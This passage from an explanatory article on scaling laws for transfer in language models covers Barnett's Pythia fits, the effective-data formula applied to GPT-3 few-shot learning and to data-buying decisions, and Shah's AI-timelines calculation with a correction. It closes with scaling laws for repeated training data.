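Here p is the amount of pre-training, f is the amount of fine-tuning data, and the other letters are fitted constants. E is the loss that remains with unlimited fine-tuning data, and G is the transfer gap. As p grows, the first term in the parentheses approaches zero and the loss approaches G × f^−b + E, so only more fine-tuning data can reduce it further. Zhang and colleagues' formula for pre-training data is the special case in which G is zero.

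Barnett fitted this formula to language models in 2024. He took 15 checkpoints of Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters. The earliest had been pre-trained on 0.5 billion tokens and the latest on 299 billion. He fine-tuned each checkpoint on ten amounts of data from each of five datasets, for 750 runs in total. The largest amount was 1,100 tokens, less than two pages of text. The last column below uses his constants to calculate how much of the loss is due to the gap with 1,000 tokens of fine-tuning data.

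| Fine-tuning data | G | b | E | G × f^−b at 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional encyclopedia | 2.570 | 0.123 | 0.538 | 1.10 |
| Statistics textbook | 1.305 | 0.126 | 1.367 | 0.55 |
| Enron emails | 0.595 | 0.159 | 1.373 | 0.20 |
| House cat genome | 0.548 | 0.228 | 2.677 | 0.11 |
| Recent mathematics papers | 0.166 | 0.059 | 1.758 | 0.11 |

Barnett expected a large gap for the cat genome because DNA is so unlike the text in Pythia's pre-training data. He attributed the small value to the high E, which suggests that the sequence contains little that a model can learn. A dataset of random digits would also have a small gap, since a model only has to learn that the digits are random. A small gap can therefore mean either that pre-training taught the model a lot about the target or that there was little to learn.

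The Enron emails were part of Pythia's pre-training data, yet their gap is more than three times that of mathematics papers written after the data was collected. If G measured only the distance between datasets, the emails should have the smaller gap. The ranking also depends on the amount of fine-tuning data, because b varies. The genome's gap is over three times that of the mathematics papers at one token of fine-tuning data, but the two are about equal at 1,000 tokens.

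The rival formula also makes a different prediction about effective data. To find it, set the loss after pre-training and f₁ tokens of fine-tuning equal to the loss with f₂ tokens and no pre-training. In the exact version of the formula, p is the number of pre-training steps plus one, so a model without pre-training has p = 1:

(A × p^−a + G) × f₁^−b + E = (A + G) × f₂^−b + E

Subtracting E from both sides and solving for f₂ gives

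f₂ = f₁ × ((A + G) / (A × p^−a + G))^(1/b)

The equation printed in Barnett's appendix has A + G × p^−a in the numerator and A + G in the denominator. That cannot be right, because it makes f₂ smaller than f₁ and would mean that pre-training always reduces effective data.

In the corrected version, the multiplier f₂ / f₁ does not depend on f₁, so pre-training makes every fine-tuning dataset seem larger by the same factor, whether it has a hundred tokens or a billion. The Python formula would give this result if α were 1. Hernandez and colleagues measured 0.18 and 0.096, so their multiplier shrinks quickly as the fine-tuning dataset grows.

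Barnett's fits cannot settle the disagreement, because he trained no models from scratch. For the fictional encyclopedia, A is about 285, so the formula predicts a loss of about 288 for a model with no pre-training and one token of data. Guessing evenly among the roughly 50,000 tokens in Pythia's vocabulary would give a loss of 10.8. With the formula's prediction for no pre-training as the baseline, the full pre-training run would multiply the data by about 4 × 10^16, which is meaningless. Comparing the first and last checkpoints stays within the range of pre-training he tested and gives a multiplier of about 5,400. Even this is uncertain, since varying b across its 95% confidence interval moves the multiplier between 1,100 and 61,000.

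Evidence from models trained from scratch favors a shrinking multiplier. Kim found that the share of effective data supplied by pre-training fell as the fine-tuning set grew, which is inconsistent with a constant multiplier. Neither formula accounts for cases where training from scratch overtakes fine-tuning, which happened with the small Python models and in *ATLAS*.

In the 2026 test closest to the original, Shabanzadeh and colleagues again used English and Python. They trained GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) on educational web text and then on 2 million to 67 million tokens of Python. With pre-training fixed at about 15 million tokens, fine-tuning gave a lower loss than training from scratch on small Python datasets, but the gap gradually closed as the datasets grew. When they increased the pre-training data along with the Python, the fine-tuned models' loss at first fell faster than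 that of models trained only on Python. That advantage weakened when they made several passes over the Python data.

A narrowing gap in loss is consistent with both formulas, because a constant multiplier on the data matters less once additional data barely lowers the loss. Telling the formulas apart requires converting the losses into effective data. Shabanzadeh and colleagues had the from-scratch runs to do this but measured only how fast the loss fell. They also used a single model size, so they could not test β.

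## Using the law to forecast

### GPT-3 and learning from a few examples

The Foresight team usually forecast by extending a measured trend, and Hernandez and colleagues did this with the transfer formula. They applied it to a model the size of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, to see whether the formula could explain few-shot learning, in which a model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt. Performance without examples is called zero-shot.

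The formula cannot handle the zero-shot case directly, because it gives no transfer at all when D_F is zero. The authors used one character of fine-tuning data as an approximation. Since 1 raised to any power is 1, only k and model size remain. For pre-training on text:

D_T = 19,000 × (1.75 × 10^11)^0.38 ≈ 19,000 × 18,700 ≈ 3.6 × 10^8 characters

The paper gives 3.7 × 10^8, and the difference comes from rounding in the published coefficients. Adding 300 characters of examples multiplies the effective data by 300^0.18, or 2.8, bringing it to about a billion characters. With code in the pre-training data, the starting figure is 4.1 × 10^9, and the examples multiply it by only 300^0.096, or 1.7.

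The second pair of figures surprised Hernandez and his co-authors a little, because they had guessed that making half of the pre-training data code would raise few-shot effective data more than tenfold. The formula gives an 11-fold advantage from including code at one character, but just under 7-fold at 300 characters.

Hernandez and his coauthors thought the multiplier of 2.8 made GPT-3's results on SuperGLUE, a set of English language-understanding tests, less surprising. GPT-3 scored 10 to 15 points higher on these tests with a few examples than with none. The connection is loose, because the coefficients describe transfer to Python and the formula does not convert effective data into test scores.

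Hernandez and colleagues called the whole analysis relatively speculative. It extends the formula to models two orders of magnitude larger and datasets five orders of magnitude smaller. It also treats examples in a prompt as fine-tuning data, although prompting does not change the model's parameters.

Their experiment on stray Python roughly tests whether the formula extends to tiny amounts of data. For a model a hundredth the size of GPT-3 and one character of fine-tuning data, the formula gives about 62 million characters. Without fine-tuning, the larger models in the experiment did about as well as if they had trained from scratch on 72 million characters of Python, or on several times more if the paper's figure for the text was really in tokens. The formula therefore seems to hold reasonably well for tiny amounts of data, so the jump in model size and the treatment of prompts are the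 weaker assumptions.

### Deciding whether to buy more data

"Scaling Laws for Transfer" also proposes a more practical forecast for developers who have a fine-tuning dataset and must decide whether to pay for more data. The developer first fine-tunes a model on 1%, 10% and all of the existing data to measure the benefit of each tenfold increase. The developer then fine-tunes smaller models on the full dataset to find which size performs only as well as the original model did with less data. This shows how large a reduction in model size has the same effect as a given reduction in data.

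The coefficients for transfer from text to Python imply that, if the trend continued, ten times more fine-tuning data would be worth about as much as a model three times larger. A developer could compare the cost of the two.

This test needs no models trained from scratch, so it requires less training than measuring D_T. It assumes the trend continues beyond the existing dataset. If the step from 10% to 100% of the data already helps much less than the step from 1% to 10%, buying more will probably disappoint. Hernandez and his coauthors had in mind expensive data, such as human judgments of what makes a good summary, but they did not try the test on such data.

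They also hoped that developers could use measurements of α to choose a mix of pre-training data. *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* uses effective data transferred to predict the loss in each domain of a fine-tuning mix, such as mathematics or code:

L = C × (n + k × m^α)^−β + E

Here n is the number of tokens from the domain itself, m is the number from all the other domains, and k × m^α is the effective data transferred. The researchers fitted the five constants for each domain by varying the amount of data from that domain between a third and three times a base amount. They then solved for the mix with the lowest total loss at a larger budget. In controlled tests, the loss in each domain averaged 0.66% above the best found by searching many mixes.

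The transfer term contributes little to this result. In the example with Llama 3.2-3B, each of three domains had 660,000 tokens, so each could draw on 1.32 million tokens from the other two. With the published constants, those tokens are equivalent to about 340 tokens of instruction-following data, 200 of code or 22 of mathematics. The method's success here must come mainly from its estimates of how quickly each domain's own data lowers the loss.

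### Shah's calculation for AI timelines

The most ambitious use of the formula was to forecast when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much compute it would take to train such a system and when someone could afford it. The report gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*.

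One of the most uncertain inputs was the horizon length. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* quotes Cotra's definition of it as the average amount of data a model must process before one can tell, with a given level of confidence, whether a small change to the model has made it better or worse. Cotra measured this in subjective seconds, where one subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in a second. Predicting the next word has a short horizon because the right answer is available immediately. Running a company might have a horizon of months. Training compute is proportional to horizon length, so the choice of horizon can change the estimate by many orders of magnitude.

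Pre-training might reduce the cost, because a model could learn mostly from a short-horizon task such as predicting text and then need only a little expensive long-horizon data. Rohin Shah, who edited the Alignment Newsletter, already expected this to save a couple of orders of magnitude. Soon after the transfer paper appeared, he used its formula to estimate the saving.

Shah started with a model of 3 × 10^14 parameters that needs 10^13 data points. Let M be the compute needed to train it from scratch on a short-horizon task. If the horizon is 10^7 times longer (for example, about four months instead of one second), each data point takes 10^7 times as much compute, so training from scratch takes 10^7 M.

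He then supposed that the developer makes the model c times larger and pre-trains it on the short-horizon task. A larger model needs more pre-training data, by a factor of c^0.8, and each data point costs c times as much to process. Pre-training therefore costs c^1.8 M. To replace the long-horizon data, transfer has to supply about 10^13 data points:

19,000 × D_F^0.18 × (3 × 10^14 × c)^0.38 = 10^13

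Solving for the fine-tuning data gives D_F ≈ 7.74 × 10^17 × c^−2.1. Shah priced this data at the same rate as before, 10^7 M for every 10^13 points, and added the two costs:

total compute = M × (c^1.8 + 7.74 × 10^11 × c^−2.1)

The first term grows with model size and the second shrinks. Their total is lowest, at about 6 × 10^5 M, when the model is 1,163 times larger. Pre-training would thus cut the compute from 10^7 M by a factor of about 16.

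Shah barely changed his timelines, since this was close to what he had expected. He warned against trusting the number, because there is no reason for the coefficients of transfer from English to Python to apply to transformative AI, and different values could change the conclusion completely. He was also unsure that the formula would hold for such large models.

The discussion continued in April 2021 in *How do scaling laws work for fine tuning*, a thread about a study that adapted pre-trained models to new tasks by changing only 0.1% of their parameters. Participants discussed whether such a model needs only as much data as one a thousand times smaller. Shah guessed that it mostly does, but thought this mattered little for timelines because someone still has to pay for pre-training, which his calculation had included. Another participant pointed out that fine-tuning a small part of a model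 still requires computation through the whole model.

That last point also exposes a problem in Shah's sum. A model c times larger needs c times as much compute for every fine-tuning example. The sum includes this factor for pre-training but seems to omit it for fine-tuning. Including it changes the total to

total compute = M × (c^1.8 + 7.74 × 10^11 × c^−1.1)

The minimum is now about 4.5 × 10^7 M, with a model roughly 10,000 times larger. This minimum is more than four times what training directly on the long-horizon task requires, so there is no longer a saving. Shah did not make this correction, and the thread's participants did not discuss it.

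The corrected figure is also unreliable because it is extremely sensitive to k. The required fine-tuning data is proportional to k^−5.6, so doubling k reduces it 47-fold. With k doubled, the corrected minimum would be about 4 × 10^6 M, less than half the figure for direct training. A single value of D_T is already uncertain by about a factor of two, as the worked example for Python showed.

The result also depends on the unit of data. The Python coefficients apply to characters, but Shah used them for data points. If a data point is more like a token of four characters, k falls by about two-thirds, and even the uncorrected sum gives a minimum of 1.1 × 10^7 M, with no saving. We cannot determine from the formula whether pre-training solves the problem of long horizons.

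Cotra's forecast later proved too late for a different reason. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible because Cotra underestimated the growth of effective compute, the quantity that Hernandez and Brown estimated in 2020.

### Which tasks are hard to automate?

Barnett proposed using transfer to compare tasks rather than to predict a date. He observed that natural language is very complex, yet AI systems learned to translate and classify it well, largely because the internet supplies so much text. The difficulty of automating a task may depend less on its complexity than on whether enough relevant data exists. In areas where such data is scarce, such as general-purpose robotics, progress may depend on how well data that is easier to collect can substitute for it. He suggested measuring this with the transfer gap,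 the part of the error that no amount of pre-training removes.

His fits illustrate how the gap could guide spending. By the last Pythia checkpoint, the pre-training term for the fictional encyclopedia had fallen to 0.05, while the gap was 2.57. Unlimited pre-training would therefore remove less than 2% of the reducible loss, while ten times more fine-tuning data would remove about 25%. For recent mathematics papers, unlimited pre-training would remove about 20% and ten times more fine-tuning data about 13%. A developer should therefore collect more fine-tuning data for the encyclopedia, but might do better with more pre-training for the mathematics papers.

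These measurements take little compute. Barnett's 750 runs together used less than a millionth of the compute Meta needed to train Llama 3 70B. If other researchers repeated the measurements for many occupations or industries, they might be able to rank those fields roughly by how much a lack of data will hold back automation.

Barnett thought it was too early to draw firm conclusions about automation from five datasets and one model size. He speculated that the gap shrinks as models grow, in which case a ranking from small models might not hold for larger ones. The gap alone can also mislead, since the cat genome's small gap does not make genetics easy to automate. Predicting text about a job is different from doing the job, so even a good loss-based measure of transfer would still have to be linked to job performance.

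### Effective data when text runs short

Forecasters also need to know how much models can improve when data is limited. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that language models' training sets would match the entire stock of public human-written text in 2026. Once fresh text runs out, developers can train on the same text several times, and they need to know how much the repetition helps.

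Hernandez worked on this question at Anthropic. In "Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data" (2022), he and his colleagues trained models on mostly unique text with a small portion repeated many times. In one case, they repeated 0.1% of the data 100 times, so the repeats made up a tenth of training. An 800-million-parameter model then performed only as well as one with half as many parameters. As in the transfer study, they converted a difference in loss into a more intuitive unit, this time model size.

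Muennighoff and colleagues returned to units of data in 2023. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, give their formula for effective data as

D_eff = U × (1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R / R*)))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a fitted constant that sets how quickly repeats lose value. If R* were 15, for example, four passes would be worth 3.7 times the unique data, and no number of passes would be worth more than 16 times the unique data.

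Like effective data transferred, this quantity is the amount of fresh target data that would give the same loss. But Muennighoff and colleagues measured the value of repeating data, while "Scaling Laws for Transfer" measured the value of a different kind of data. It also trained on repeated Python, but stopped each run at its lowest held-out loss, so its measurements exclude the harm from further repetition.

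That harm is what the 2023 formula misses. D_eff can level off but never fall, just as the transfer formula can never give a negative D_T. Lovelace and colleagues trained hundreds of models, with up to 1 billion parameters and 16 passes, and found that the formula predicted too low a loss when repetition was heavy. They kept the full count of tokens and added a separate penalty for overfitting. In its simplest form, their law is

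L = E + A / N^α + B / (U × (1 + R))^β + P × R × N / U

The last term is the penalty, and P is its fitted strength. The penalty grows with the number of repeats and with the size of the model relative to the unique data. With repeated data, a larger model learns more from each pass but also overfits sooner, whereas in the transfer formula a larger model always gets more out of its pre-training.

To test the law, they trained the combination of model size and passes that each formula predicted would be best for a given budget. With 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 operations, the 2023 formula led to a 950-million-parameter model and seven passes. The new law, in a version with more fitted constants, led to 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. The larger model reached a perplexity of 17.7, compared with 19.3. (Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better.)

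The penalty also depends heavily on training settings. Lovelace and colleagues found that weight decay ten times the standard strength reduced it by about 70%. Under the earlier law, the best achievable loss with 100 million unique tokens stops improving at around 10^18 to 10^19 operations and then gets worse. Baron and colleagues avoided this by adjusting the learning rate and weight decay for each run and averaging the predictions of several separately trained models. Their loss fell from 3.27 at 10^19 operations to below 3.20 at 10^20, while the loss with the earlier recipe never fell below 3.35.

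A forecast of when data will run short therefore depends on training methods and the supply of text. It also depends on how well other kinds of data can substitute for the missing kind. These laws for repeated data leave out that substitution, which "Scaling Laws for Transfer" (2021) measured for Python.
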